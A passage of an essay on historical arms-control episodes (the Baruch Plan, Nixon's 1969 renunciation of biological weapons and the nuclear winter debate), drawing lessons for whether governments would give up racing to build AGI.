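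Gromyko also spoke of a danger to humanity. He said atomic bombs were weapons for attacking cities, and their first victims would be women, children, the old and the sick. But his terms were as lopsided as Baruch's, because the United States would have had to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians think Moscow made the offer for propaganda and never expected Washington to accept it.

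On 30 December 1946, the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals. Ten members voted for it, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and the plan never took effect.

### Would fairer terms have worked?

Some writers blame the Baruch Plan's terms for its failure. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* summarises work by Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), who conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to cement American dominance. The Soviet statements of 1946 fit this explanation, but Soviet diplomats would have said the same things if Stalin had been determined to refuse any plan.

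The Soviet archives give more support to the view that Stalin was already committed to building a bomb when Baruch presented his plan. The historian David Holloway examined messages between Stalin and his diplomats for the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb.

The messages also show that the Soviet position could shift. On 12 October 1946 Skobel'tsyn warned his superiors that the Soviet stance was weak because it seemed to reject all verification. On 7 November Molotov told Stalin that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for leaving out international control, and suggested adding special inspection bodies. Stalin agreed two days later.

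Stalin followed the talks closely, but Holloway does not conclude that better terms might have led to an agreement. He notes that Stalin's attention does not mean he thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Stalin also wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its atomic monopoly, and a reasonable-sounding alternative helped him do that.

Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up building a bomb. He added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. Gromyko was recalling another man's thinking from decades earlier, and his account leaves open whether Stalin might have acted differently if he had expected the Americans to disarm. Other evidence suggests he would not have: Zaidi and Dafoe report that Stalin did not seem to fear either the bomb or an arms race, and that he thought he could catch up or compensate with larger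 conventional forces.

Washington was hardly more willing than Moscow to accept international control. By mid-1946 the administration had given up whatever hope it had for such control and was negotiating for propaganda value. General Groves had persuaded Truman that the American nuclear monopoly would last for many years, and many officials thought it gave them power over Moscow. But the United States had only about seven bombs at the end of 1946, a secret that an early exchange of information would have revealed.

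Fairer terms would therefore have needed a different American government as well as a different Soviet one. They would also have been hard to design, because only the United States had bombs and any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed Soviet sites to attack. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that each of several causes was probably enough to produce it. The stronger case is that Stalin would have refused even fairer terms, although historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. Baruch's terms made refusal easier to defend and the charge of monopoly believable.

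### Two lessons that are easy to confuse

The Baruch Plan cannot establish that appeals to a shared danger fail with a rival, because Moscow never received the warning without unequal terms attached. It may support the narrower lesson that such appeals fail when the speaker attaches such terms. In December 1946 Gromyko sent home the wording of the draft report in a telegram from the Wilson Center (1946) archive. The draft warned that national competition over atomic energy put the security of all peoples at risk, and presented the American system of control as the only remedy.

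The best chance to try the warning on its own came in 1944, before anyone had a bomb to surrender. Bohr urged Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and start talks on controlling it. Churchill thought Bohr was close to committing a serious crime. Soviet spies had already told Moscow about the project, so an approach then might not have won much trust, but it would not have required Stalin to accept another country's monopoly.

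The scientists' campaign also did not test the effect of fear on Soviet leaders, since its audience was American. Smithsonian Magazine's *Atomic Energy Campaign* (2023) attributes its failure to the scientists' disagreements and poor organisation, but even a better-run campaign could not have put public pressure on Stalin. A speaker in Time's *Cult of Doom* doubted that lurid descriptions could frighten the Soviet leadership, arguing that men who scare that easily do not become dictators. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff feared that impressing the horrors of atomic war on democratic publics, while people in police states remained unaware of them, would endanger the United States.

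The narrower lesson fits the facts better but is not proved either, because Stalin might well have rejected equal terms too. Reactive devaluation, the tendency to discount a proposal because a rival made it, may also have played a part, but it is hard to detect when the proposal itself gave Moscow such good reasons for distrust. It is hard to detect in Chinese suspicion of American proposals on AI for the same reason.

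Writers on AI have drawn broader conclusions from the plan's failure. *Cold War to Code War*, from ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, takes it as a sign that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when humanity would benefit. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) concludes that agreements are hard, especially with dictatorships, and that even the best people negotiating in the best faith can get nowhere. Soviet leaders did guard their sovereignty, but the Americans were also unwilling to give up their bombs first, and by the second half of 1946 neither government was negotiating in good faith.

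## Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in 1969

In 1946 Baruch offered to give up American bombs only after the Soviet Union had accepted international control. President Richard Nixon asked for nothing in return when he gave up biological weapons, which are used to spread disease, on 25 November 1969. In secret papers, his advisers argued mainly that the weapons were of little use to a country that already had nuclear ones. Taken alone, Nixon's statement that they had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" would suggest that he disarmed because of a danger to everyone.

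### The review

The United States had been developing biological weapons since the Second World War. In PBS's *plague war*, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson describes a very extensive programme with sites in Maryland, Utah and Arkansas. Public criticism grew during the Vietnam War, when American forces used tear gas and herbicides. In 1968 thousands of sheep died near the Army's testing ground in Utah after a nerve-gas trial.

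Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, expected the criticism to get worse. On 30 April 1969 he asked Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, for a review, as Wampler recounts in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (2001), a guide to the declassified papers. On 28 May Kissinger ordered a review of both chemical and biological weapons in National Security Study Memorandum 59 (NSSM 59).

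Meselson had once been Kissinger's colleague at Harvard, and had encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against biological warfare. The two men ran into each other at an airport, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012). Meselson later wrote several papers for Kissinger. One, from September 1969, was about the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war and which the United States had never ratified.

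Meselson's influence in 1969 is hard to judge, because the president's own science advisers had reached the same conclusion that summer and recommended ending all offensive work and destroying the stocks. Lee DuBridge, who passed their advice to Kissinger in October, also wanted any such decision to be widely publicized. He thought earlier American policy had left "a large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity".

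The officials conducting the review considered four options. The United States could keep all its biological weapons, keep only those meant to incapacitate people, do research for both attack and defence, or do research for defence alone. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, preferred defensive research alone.

Nixon met his advisers on 18 November, and Mauroni reprints the minutes in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (2014). General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said the weapons were a cheap deterrent, at $7 million a year for the agents and the means of delivering them. He also pointed out that nobody could verify what the Soviets had. Laird said biological weapons did not deter anyone. DuBridge doubted their value for retaliation, since an attack might take two weeks to show its effects and a reply might take another two.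 Wheeler then admitted that the Joint Chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones, and wanted a minimal defensive research programme.

A week later Kissinger sent out Nixon's decision as the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (NSDM 35, 1969). The United States would renounce all biological warfare, arrange to dispose of its stocks and support the principles of a treaty that Britain had drafted. Its research would be only for defence, but could include any "offensive aspects" that scientists needed to understand to plan that defence.

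### Two meanings of "uncontrollable"

In October, National Security Council staff had already called biological weapons "relatively uncontrollable" in their summary of the review, meaning that a commander could not be confident of confining the effects, even within a large target area. They also thought the weapons were unreliable, too slow for retaliation and probably redundant in an all-out nuclear war. They concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility".

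Kissinger gave Nixon similar reasons the day before the November meeting. He wrote that nuclear weapons already deterred a large biological attack and that nobody could be sure how well biological weapons would work. Using them first might escalate a war, and most nations would consider it illegal.

Nixon's staff used "uncontrollable" to describe a defect in the weapons. In his public statement, Nixon used it to describe a danger to humanity, and added that biological weapons might cause global epidemics and harm the health of future generations. The worry was real, since DuBridge had told the November meeting that scientists did not know how such diseases would spread. But Nixon's advisers wrote much more about military value and political drawbacks. Both the defect and the danger were reasons to give up the weapons, and Nixon chose the one more likely to appeal to the public.

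Nixon cared a good deal about that appeal. At the meeting he called public relations "very important" and asked for a statement presenting the decision as an example of good leadership with national security in mind. The day after the announcement, he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could not have done the same, because he had lacked the confidence of the public and of world leaders.

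Laird also saw renouncing biological weapons as a way to protect chemical ones. He told the meeting that the United States was "on the verge of losing" its chemical weapons, because people who opposed biological warfare tended to oppose chemical warfare too. NSDM 35 accordingly begins by abolishing the term "chemical and biological warfare", and the United States gave up much less than it would have if it had acted out of a general horror of such weapons.

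| Type of weapon | Decision in 1969–70 | What the United States kept |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | Renounced entirely | Defensive research |
| Toxins | Renounced entirely | Defensive research |
| Lethal chemical | No first use | Stocks for retaliation |
| Incapacitating chemical | No first use | Research and a small stock |
| Tear gas and herbicides | Not covered by the renunciation | The option of using them in war |

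The plan to protect chemical weapons only partly worked. Mauroni complains that Congress kept treating chemical and biological weapons together, which made it hard to modernise the chemical stocks.

### What the field trials had found

The claim that biological weapons were unpredictable was questionable. In the 1960s American forces had tested them in large field trials, many in the Pacific. The journalist David Hoffman later read several thousand pages of reports, which suggested that the weapons could cause heavy casualties over wide areas. Hoffman asked how this fitted with Nixon's words in his emails to Meselson, *nixon decision of 1969* (2010).

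The reports may have been too favourable. Their author worked on the programme, and Hoffman found a memo about serious errors in its casualty calculations. Meselson had heard second-hand that an Army general considered the reports inaccurate and the trials unsatisfactory. Trials could show how a weapon performed during the test, but not whether a disease would keep spreading through a population. It was therefore fair to call an epidemic "unpredictable", even if the word did not suit the trials.

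Richard Garwin, one of Nixon's science advisers, said that the advisers had access to the test results. Michael Guhin, the Kissinger aide who assembled the papers for the decision, thought Nixon might have received a summary. Guhin and Meselson believed that broader considerations had determined Nixon's decision. Meselson suspected that Nixon would have paid little attention to the tests and had simply thought that biological weapons would make the world harder to manage.

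Jonathan Tucker, who wrote several histories of chemical and biological weapons, thought it more plausible that Nixon had a calculated purpose. His article *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a suggestion that American planners feared poorer countries would acquire biological weapons as a "poor man's atomic bomb", and that Nixon played down their military value to discourage other governments from pursuing them. Tucker called that message misleading because the trials had shown how many people the weapons could kill. He also thought pressure over Vietnam had probably contributed to the decision.

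Meselson had been making a related argument for years. After visiting Fort Detrick, the Army's biological research centre, in 1963, he wondered why the United States, the richest nuclear power, would want to develop a cheap weapon that others could copy, when it had more to lose than to gain if mass killing became affordable.

This was a good reason to give the weapons up, but there is little evidence that it influenced Nixon. Kissinger did not list it among the arguments for the option Nixon chose. "Massive" was also an odd word if Nixon wanted to make the weapons unattractive, since a weak state looking for a deterrent might want massive consequences.

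### Toxins

The announcement did not settle whether the renunciation covered toxins, which are poisons that living things make. Unlike germs, toxins do not multiply, so officials could class them as chemical weapons and keep them. The *New York Times* soon reported that officials disagreed about this, according to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. Kissinger then ordered a second review in *National Security Study Memorandum 85*, due by 16 January 1970.

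The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep all toxins, while Laird wanted to keep only those that chemists could make without using living organisms. Nixon rejected both positions in February 1970 and renounced toxins however they were made.

Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview with Meselson, gives him full credit for the decision to renounce toxins. He wrote a paper on toxins for private circulation that January, and his influence is easier to believe here than in the earlier decision, when nearly every agency already agreed with him. But keeping toxins would also have made the November announcement look like a trick, which was reason enough for a president so concerned with publicity. Nixon was also not giving up much. Guhin had told Kissinger in December that the Joint Chiefs thought only one of the toxins was worth further research.

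### The treaty

Britain had proposed a separate ban on biological weapons before Nixon's announcement. The Soviet Union wanted to ban chemical and biological weapons together, which the United States would not do. In March 1971 Moscow dropped this demand, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. It took effect in 1975 and prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. More than 100 countries signed it.

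The American decision probably made the treaty possible. NSC staff had noted in 1969 that the United States could support the British draft only if it limited itself to defensive research, since it could hardly support a ban on weapons it was still making. It is much less clear whether Nixon's description of the danger persuaded anyone abroad. Governments had condemned germ warfare since 1925, and most had no biological weapons to give up.

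The treaty has no verification system. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action. Kissinger had warned Nixon in 1969 that the British draft did not provide for on-site inspections, and that nobody favoured accepting it as it stood. The United States later accepted a treaty with the same weakness. It had already decided to give up the weapons, so even a treaty that bound others loosely was a gain.

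Negotiators later spent years on a protocol that would have added monitoring, but the George W. Bush administration rejected it in July 2001. Officials doubted that it could detect cheating and worried that inspectors would interfere with defensive research and expose companies' secrets.

### The Soviet expansion

The Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1972 and then greatly expanded its own biological weapons programme. Around 1973 it began setting up Biopreparat, a network of institutes disguised as a civilian biotechnology organisation. The programme as a whole eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

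In April and May 1979, anthrax killed between 66 and 300 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, according to Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and seized doctors' records. The CIA asked Meselson to help assess the evidence, and he at first found the Soviet explanation plausible. In 1992 he led a team to the city, and the team traced the outbreak to a military laboratory. By then President Boris Yeltsin was acknowledging the programme, and he admitted that it had continued throughout the Cold War, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future*.

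Many Soviet officials did not believe that the Americans had stopped. Ken Alibek, once deputy head of Biopreparat, recalled in his 1999 memoir *Biohazard* that he and his colleagues thought the United States had just hidden its programme better. Alibek had defected by then, and his superiors had an interest in telling their scientists that they were only keeping up. Still, the disbelief was understandable, because the United States had kept its laboratories' defensive work partly secret and allowed research into offensive techniques. It had also given up only weapons that its own officials considered nearly useless, so the renunciation was weak evidence of its sincerity.

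American intelligence agencies gave Moscow further reasons for doubt. Raymond Garthoff, a diplomat and former CIA analyst, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2000 that the FBI had used double agents to feed Soviet military intelligence false reports that a secret American biological programme was continuing despite the renunciation. The FBI and the Army had earlier used a sergeant, Joseph Cassidy, to pass the Soviets false information about nerve gas. Such operations could lead a rival to waste money on pointless research, but the reports about biological weapons also contradicted Nixon's renunciation.

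The CIA had also kept a small stock of biological agents and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, in violation of Nixon's order. A Senate committee made this public in 1975. Wampler thinks such revelations were probably an important motive for the Soviet programme. They may have helped justify continuing it, but they came too late to explain an expansion that was already under way.

Nobody can say how much the deception mattered, because the most important Soviet military files remain closed. The programme had started decades before 1969, and Soviet biologists had their own reason to support its expansion. They wanted money for molecular biology, in which their country had fallen behind, and the armed forces were the best source. Soviet leaders could also have believed Nixon and expanded the programme anyway, because a rival that had really disarmed gave them a chance to take the lead.

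Despite Nixon's statement, Alibek still expected to find evidence of a hidden programme when he joined a Soviet delegation that toured the former American sites in December 1991. The visit convinced him that there was none.

### What the wording achieved

Nixon and his advisers had agreed on the policy before anyone wrote his statement, so the statement did not cause the decision, but it made the decision easier to defend. A president who calls a weapon useless invites people to ask why the country spent 25 years on it, and one who says he wants to reassure a rival may seem weak. Nixon could instead present himself as prudent for giving up a weapon that no sensible commander would want to release. His reputation as a firm anti-communist probably helped too.

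The statement was less effective with the Soviet Union. A government that believed germ weapons were uncontrollable should have lost interest in them, whatever it thought of American honesty. But Soviet scientists had a large programme and could judge this claim for themselves. Any who had learned of the Pacific trials would have had grounds to think it was false.

Because it had nuclear weapons, the United States could safely renounce biological weapons on its own. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with risks of 5% and 10%, each state did better to race. If both states have a substitute weapon, winning is worth only 1 instead of 10, and losing costs only 1. A state whose rival holds back then gets −4 by racing and 0 by holding back. If the rival races, the state gets −10 by racing and −6 by holding back. Holding back is now the better choice in both cases, even though the risks are unchanged.

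### What would have to be true of AGI

A government would give up AGI as Nixon gave up germ weapons only if something else provided most of the same security. Nuclear weapons might do so, perhaps together with narrower AI systems. But people who present AGI as a strategic prize say that it would overcome existing defences, possibly including nuclear deterrents. A government that believes them has no substitute for AGI, even if it is also told that AGI is uncontrollable.

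The government would also have to believe that AGI is uncontrollable in the military sense as well as the public one. A system that its owner cannot direct is a bad weapon, as is a disease that may infect the attacker's own troops. Officials would have to think that this defect will last, which is harder to argue for AI than for germs because they can see AI companies getting better at making their systems obey. A government may accept that AGI would be dangerous today and conclude that it should pay for more research into control, or try to lead.

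Giving up biological weapons had almost no economic cost. The laboratories could turn to medicine, and Fort Detrick became a centre for cancer research. AI is already valuable to businesses, doctors and scientists, so a ban would have to cover only the most dangerous systems. The clause in NSDM 35 about offensive research shows how hard it is to separate permitted work from forbidden work, even for biological weapons. Permitted and forbidden AI systems would use the same computers and much of the same knowledge.

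Finally, the United States could remain secure even if the Soviet Union cheated. The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention for most of two decades, and American nuclear weapons still deterred it from attacking. If AGI gave its owner a decisive advantage, one successful violation might decide the contest. A government that expected such an advantage would need reliable verification before it gave up AGI, and the convention never had any.

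## Nuclear winter in the 1980s and since

Nixon could safely give up germ weapons because the United States had nuclear ones. But in 1983 five American scientists argued that a large nuclear war would darken and cool much of the planet, so a country that destroyed its enemy without being attacked in return might still starve. Few warnings about weapons are more similar to the claim that AGI would endanger whoever builds it first. American and Soviet scientists could test the argument with computer models, but each government used it mainly to support its existing policies.

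### From burning cities to failed harvests

Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and the astronomer Carl Sagan published *Nuclear winter* in *Science* on 23 December 1983. The paper became known as TTAPS, after their initials. Some of them had studied Mars, where dust storms warmed the upper air and cooled the ground. Sagan (1983) wrote in *Nuclear Winter*, an article for the Sunday magazine *Parade*, that they then calculated how much volcanic eruptions should cool the Earth and got results close to the measured cooling of a fraction of a degree.

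At first, the team thought mainly about dust. In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks, who were writing about the ozone layer, pointed out that the fires after a nuclear war would also produce enormous amounts of smoke.

The flash of a nuclear explosion sets fire to buildings and forests, and the blast breaks gas pipes and fuel tanks. Burning cities give off black, oily smoke that absorbs sunlight. If the fires merge into a firestorm, the rising hot air can carry soot into the stratosphere, the dry layer above the weather. Rain soon washes soot out of the lower air, but soot in the stratosphere can stay for years. Sunlight heats it, which makes it rise higher, and winds spread it around the hemisphere in a week or two. The ground beneath gets less sunlight and cools, far more in the middle of continents than near the sea, and crops fail.

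Even slight cooling can ruin harvests. The 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia lowered the average global temperature by about 1°C, and severe frosts followed in Europe and America the next summer. In the *Foreign Affairs* article *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, Sagan (1983) wrote that 1°C of cooling would nearly end wheat growing in Canada, and that a fall of 12 to 15°C would wipe out American wheat and corn.

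The TTAPS team modelled several dozen hypothetical nuclear wars, and Sagan described five of them in *Foreign Affairs*. A megaton is the explosive power of a million tons of TNT.

| Imaginary war | Total power (megatons) | Explosions | Share of power used on urban or industrial targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: cities and military targets | 5,000 | 10,400 | 20% |
| Military targets only | 3,000 | 2,250 | 0% |
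| Cities only | 100 | 1,000 | 100% |
| Military targets only, pessimistic assumptions | 5,000 | 700 | 0% |
| Cities and military targets, pessimistic assumptions | 10,000 | 16,160 | 15% |

TTAPS predicted that many wars of several thousand megatons would cut daylight to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures to between −15 and −25°C. In its baseline scenario, temperatures stayed below freezing for about three months.

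The cities-only war caused the most surprise. It used less than 1% of the explosive power of the world's strategic weapons, yet daylight fell about as far as in the baseline war. This was partly because the team assumed that 3.3% of the material burned in city centres would rise as smoke in the cities-only war, but only 1.1% in the baseline war.

The model also had only one dimension, height, so it had no oceans to warm the land and no winds to spread the smoke unevenly. Sagan told readers that a fuller model might reduce the cooling by about 30%, for example from 40°C to 30°C, but he left this correction out of the rest of the article "to provide a small margin of safety".

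### The campaign

Nearly 100 scientists discussed the findings at a private meeting in Massachusetts in April 1983. Sagan's *Parade* article appeared on 30 October and went to more than 10 million Americans, according to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*. A public conference opened in Washington the next day. The paper in *Science* followed almost eight weeks later.

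Critics objected to this order of events. *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a sceptical account in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, reports that Porter, who had worked on the publicity, said the recent American invasion of Grenada had helped it, because the military had restricted reporting from the island and journalists came home needing another story. Experts had examined the findings at the April meeting, before the public heard of them, but other scientists could not yet check the calculations.

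On 20 November Sagan appeared on ABC after *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. He compared the superpowers to two enemies in a room awash with gasoline, one with 9,000 matches and the other with 7,000, each worrying about who was ahead (transcript at Retro Report). Comparisons of arsenal size had driven the missile-gap alarm, and Sagan was trying to make them look absurd.

He also knew that frightened people may stop thinking about a danger if they see nothing they can do about it. He proposed cutting the world's nuclear arsenals by more than 90%, which few of his viewers could do much to bring about.

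### An attack that defeats itself

Sagan wrote his *Foreign Affairs* article for people who might influence nuclear strategy. They already knew that nuclear war would be terrible, and many worried that one side might destroy the other's missiles in a surprise attack and then demand surrender. Sagan argued that such an attack would be suicidal even if the victim "does not lift a finger to retaliate".

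The argument depended on Sagan's very rough estimate that 500 to 2,000 warheads would be enough to trigger a climatic catastrophe. The United States had about 1,050 land-based strategic missiles and the Soviet Union about 1,400, and each also had bomber bases and command centres. An attacker would need two or three warheads for each target, or 2,200 to 4,500 in all. The attack would therefore exceed Sagan's threshold, and within days the wind would start carrying its effects back to the attacker.

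In the earlier worked example, *q* was the chance of catastrophe when only one state races. Sagan made the same kind of claim about nuclear war, that a one-sided attack would be dangerous even if the enemy did not retaliate. He added that this knowledge would deter only leaders who had it, so both governments needed to understand the science.

But his argument was about using the weapons, and a government could accept it and still keep them or replace them with different ones, as Sagan foresaw. Accurate, low-powered warheads that burrowed underground before exploding would start few fires, and he called them the perfect first-strike weapon for a world that believed in nuclear winter. A smaller power might also build 500 to 2,000 warheads to make the great powers take it seriously.

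### Moscow's use of the idea

Sagan thanked Soviet colleagues for "independent confirmations" of the danger. The mathematician Vladimir Aleksandrov had done the main Soviet work with Georgiy Stenchikov at the Academy of Sciences in Moscow. American officials soon questioned how independent their work was.

CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), a secret assessment that the American intelligence agencies completed that December, concluded that the Soviet research came almost entirely from American ideas, data and models. Aleksandrov had studied in the United States under a scientific exchange and had obtained two versions of an American climate model, and he ran a simplified form of it on a slow Soviet computer. The assessment credited the Soviet team with two modest advances. The team was the first to test the idea in three dimensions, and it later let the smoke move with the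 winds. These were useful checks on how the atmosphere might respond, but they could not confirm how much smoke burning cities would produce, because the team had taken its smoke estimates from American work.

The analysts also described a large Soviet propaganda campaign aimed first at scientists abroad, who might then persuade Western voters and leaders that the American arsenal was too big. Soviet scientists presented the effects as certain and severe in public but admitted substantial doubts in private. *Soviet Exploitation of the "Nuclear Winter" Hypothesis* (Goure 1985) examined the subject for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency, and Goure studied it for the agency again the following year. These judgements came from an opponent at a tense moment in the Cold War, but the Soviet government did control what its scientists published.

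It is harder to say what Soviet leaders believed. Yevgeny Velikhov, the physicist who promoted the research, said he had briefed the foreign minister, the defence minister and a former chief of the general staff. Soviet leaders had reason to listen, since prevailing winds could bring smoke from Europe and America to the Soviet Union sooner than Soviet smoke would reach the United States. The American analysts still expected no change in Soviet forces. They thought the science had not yet convinced Moscow, but their main reason was that Soviet leaders could see no sign that the United States was changing its own forces because of it.

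### The Pentagon's reply

Washington did not change its forces either. Congress ordered the Defense Department to report on the subject, and Reagan's defence secretary responded in March 1985 with *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (Weinberger, 1985). He accepted the basic account of how fires would lead to cooling, but said that nobody could predict the amount of cooling, even roughly. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences had recently called severe effects a "clear possibility", while stressing the uncertainties.

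Weinberger had good grounds for some of his doubts. A new study had estimated the smoke from fires outside cities for 3,500 hypothetical targets, month by month. It found about 30 times less smoke than TTAPS in July and almost 300 times less in January. But these estimates revealed little about smoke from burning cities, which worried Sagan most.

Weinberger then argued that nuclear winter would "only strengthen the basic imperative" of preventing nuclear war, and that the United States was already pursuing this goal in the right ways. He said a freeze on new weapons would be a mistake because more accurate weapons could have smaller warheads and start fewer fires. He also said the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan to shoot down missiles in flight, would keep warheads from exploding. Weinberger claimed that even a single layer of defence might protect the climate better than any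 cuts Moscow was likely to accept soon.

Sagan had already answered this. Optimists expected 5 to 30% of missiles to get through such defences, but he thought most competent estimates were at least 50%. If the Soviet Union launched 10,000 warheads and only 5% got through, 500 would still explode, the low end of his threshold for nuclear winter. Moscow might also build more missiles to overwhelm the defences.

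Weinberger also rejected the idea that fear of nuclear winter would deter the Soviets on its own, since the United States could not know whether they believed in it. This was a reasonable objection to relying on a shared danger. But he complained that the Soviets had ignored an American request for data from their old nuclear tests and large fires. That data might have helped both sides reach a common view.

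Some government scientists took the danger more seriously than Weinberger's conclusions suggest. The National Security Archive (2024) describes a 1983 internal study at Lawrence Livermore, which designs American nuclear weapons. The study estimated that a full-scale war could cut sunlight in the Northern Hemisphere by at least 90% and cool the continents by up to 30°C. In 1985 an unofficial study for the Pentagon examined what nuclear winter might mean for strategy and targeting. A civil defence spokesman quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter* said his agency had not looked into the long-range implications.

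### Whether it helped to cut the arsenals

Reagan and Gorbachev both referred to nuclear winter. In February 1985 Reagan told *The New York Times* that scientists feared a nuclear war could wipe out the earth as people knew it, and he recalled a 19th-century summer spoiled by a volcano. He also called nuclear winter "theoretically possible", according to the National Security Archive. Gorbachev said in a 2000 interview that Soviet and American models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control* (Ingram, 2023) says there is strong evidence that nuclear winter had some significant effect on both men's thinking before their 1985 and 1986 summits, but cites none.

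These statements show that the idea had reached both leaders, but it probably had little effect on what they agreed. Reagan had proposed the main terms of the INF Treaty in 1981. In 1982 his administration proposed cutting strategic missile warheads by about a third. He announced his missile defence plan in March 1983, seven months before the *Parade* article, and said then that he wanted to make nuclear weapons obsolete.

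The size of the cuts also counts against a large effect. Leaders who had accepted Sagan's threshold would have tried to get below 2,000 warheads. The INF Treaty eliminated fewer than 3,000 missiles when the two countries had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. The START treaty of 1991 still allowed each side 6,000 strategic warheads under its counting rules. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev did discuss abolishing all nuclear weapons, but the talks failed over missile defence, which the Pentagon had justified partly as protection against nuclear winter.

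Gorbachev had other strong motives. He wanted to cut military spending, and the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 had given him direct experience of a nuclear disaster. His statement of 2000 deserves some weight because he had no obvious need to credit the scientists. But politicians looking back like to present their choices as responses to evidence, and Soviet officials had been citing nuclear winter in public long before they changed their policy. The idea of nuclear winter may well have strengthened his wish for an agreement.

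The idea may have had more influence on countries without nuclear weapons. Sagan had pointed out that India, Brazil or Nigeria could collapse without a bomb falling on them. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, writes that the prospect of severe climatic disruption was an important reason why supporters backed the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. No country with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty.

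### A milder winter

In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, climate scientists at the National Center for Atmospheric Research, challenged TTAPS in *Foreign Affairs*. Their three-dimensional model included oceans and allowed rain to remove smoke, and it produced much less cooling. People soon called the result a nuclear autumn. Thompson and Schneider considered human extinction very unlikely and rejected the idea of a sharp threshold. Without the threshold, nobody could confidently say that a first strike would be suicide. They still expected serious damage to crops, including in countries far from the war.

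Sagan had made himself easy to attack by leaving out a correction he knew about and by basing his strategic argument on the threshold. Ross recounts that Edward Teller, the Livermore physicist who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb, called him a "propagandizer". In 1991, Sagan warned that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might disrupt farming across much of Asia. The smoke stayed too low to do so, and his reputation suffered further.

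The political damage from the overstatement is difficult to measure. Weinberger had dismissed Sagan's conclusions a year before Thompson and Schneider published, and he would probably have done so whatever the predicted temperatures. Interest also faded because the Cold War was ending. But the overstatement was unnecessary, because the case for famine never required a deep freeze. The intelligence analysts of 1984 thought the early models had greatly exaggerated the smoke, but they wrote that the cooling could cause significant crop damage in some areas even if the predictions were ten times too high.

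### Famine estimates and continuing doubts

Research revived in 2007, when Toon, Turco and others modelled a war between India and Pakistan. Since then researchers have shifted their emphasis from freezing temperatures to food. Ingram summarises a 2022 study by Lili Xia and colleagues, who estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could starve five billion people within three years. Even a limited nuclear war might starve more than a billion, most of them in countries that took no part.

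Scientists at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, disagreed, concluding in 2018 that a war between India and Pakistan would probably not affect the global climate in this way. The dispute is mainly about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. Smoke from Canadian forest fires in 2017 rose as high as 23 kilometres and stayed in the stratosphere for over eight months. This showed that sunlight can lift smoke as the models predict, but not how much soot a burning modern city would produce.

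Ross notes that the two sides have long divided by employer. University scientists and civilian agencies usually find severe effects, while scientists at the weapons laboratories usually stress the uncertainties. Ross thinks the laboratories' interest in new weapons has influenced their judgement. Many of the university scientists believe their findings weaken the case for a first-strike capability, but neither side's motives are evidence about how cities burn.

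Congress asked the National Academies for an independent review. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) proposed four war scenarios for future study, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. It did no modelling of its own and did not predict the results of any scenario. It found that many earlier studies had assumed far larger wars than today's stockpiles allow, and that uncertainty is especially large about the fires and their smoke and about how human societies would respond. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

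During the review, a Los Alamos scientist, Manvendra Dubey, told the committee that the research had implications for national security, because the United States was "science-driven" and other nations were not. On that reasoning, the United States would be the only country to hold back if no other country believed in nuclear winter. In the 1940s, the American Joint Chiefs had made a similar complaint about atomic warnings.

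### One minute of information

Ingram, a researcher at Cambridge University, tested how the warning affects ordinary people. In January 2023 he surveyed 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons through an online polling company. Half of each group answered questions about nuclear winter and then spent a minute looking at two graphics based on the 2022 famine study. The other half saw nothing about nuclear winter.

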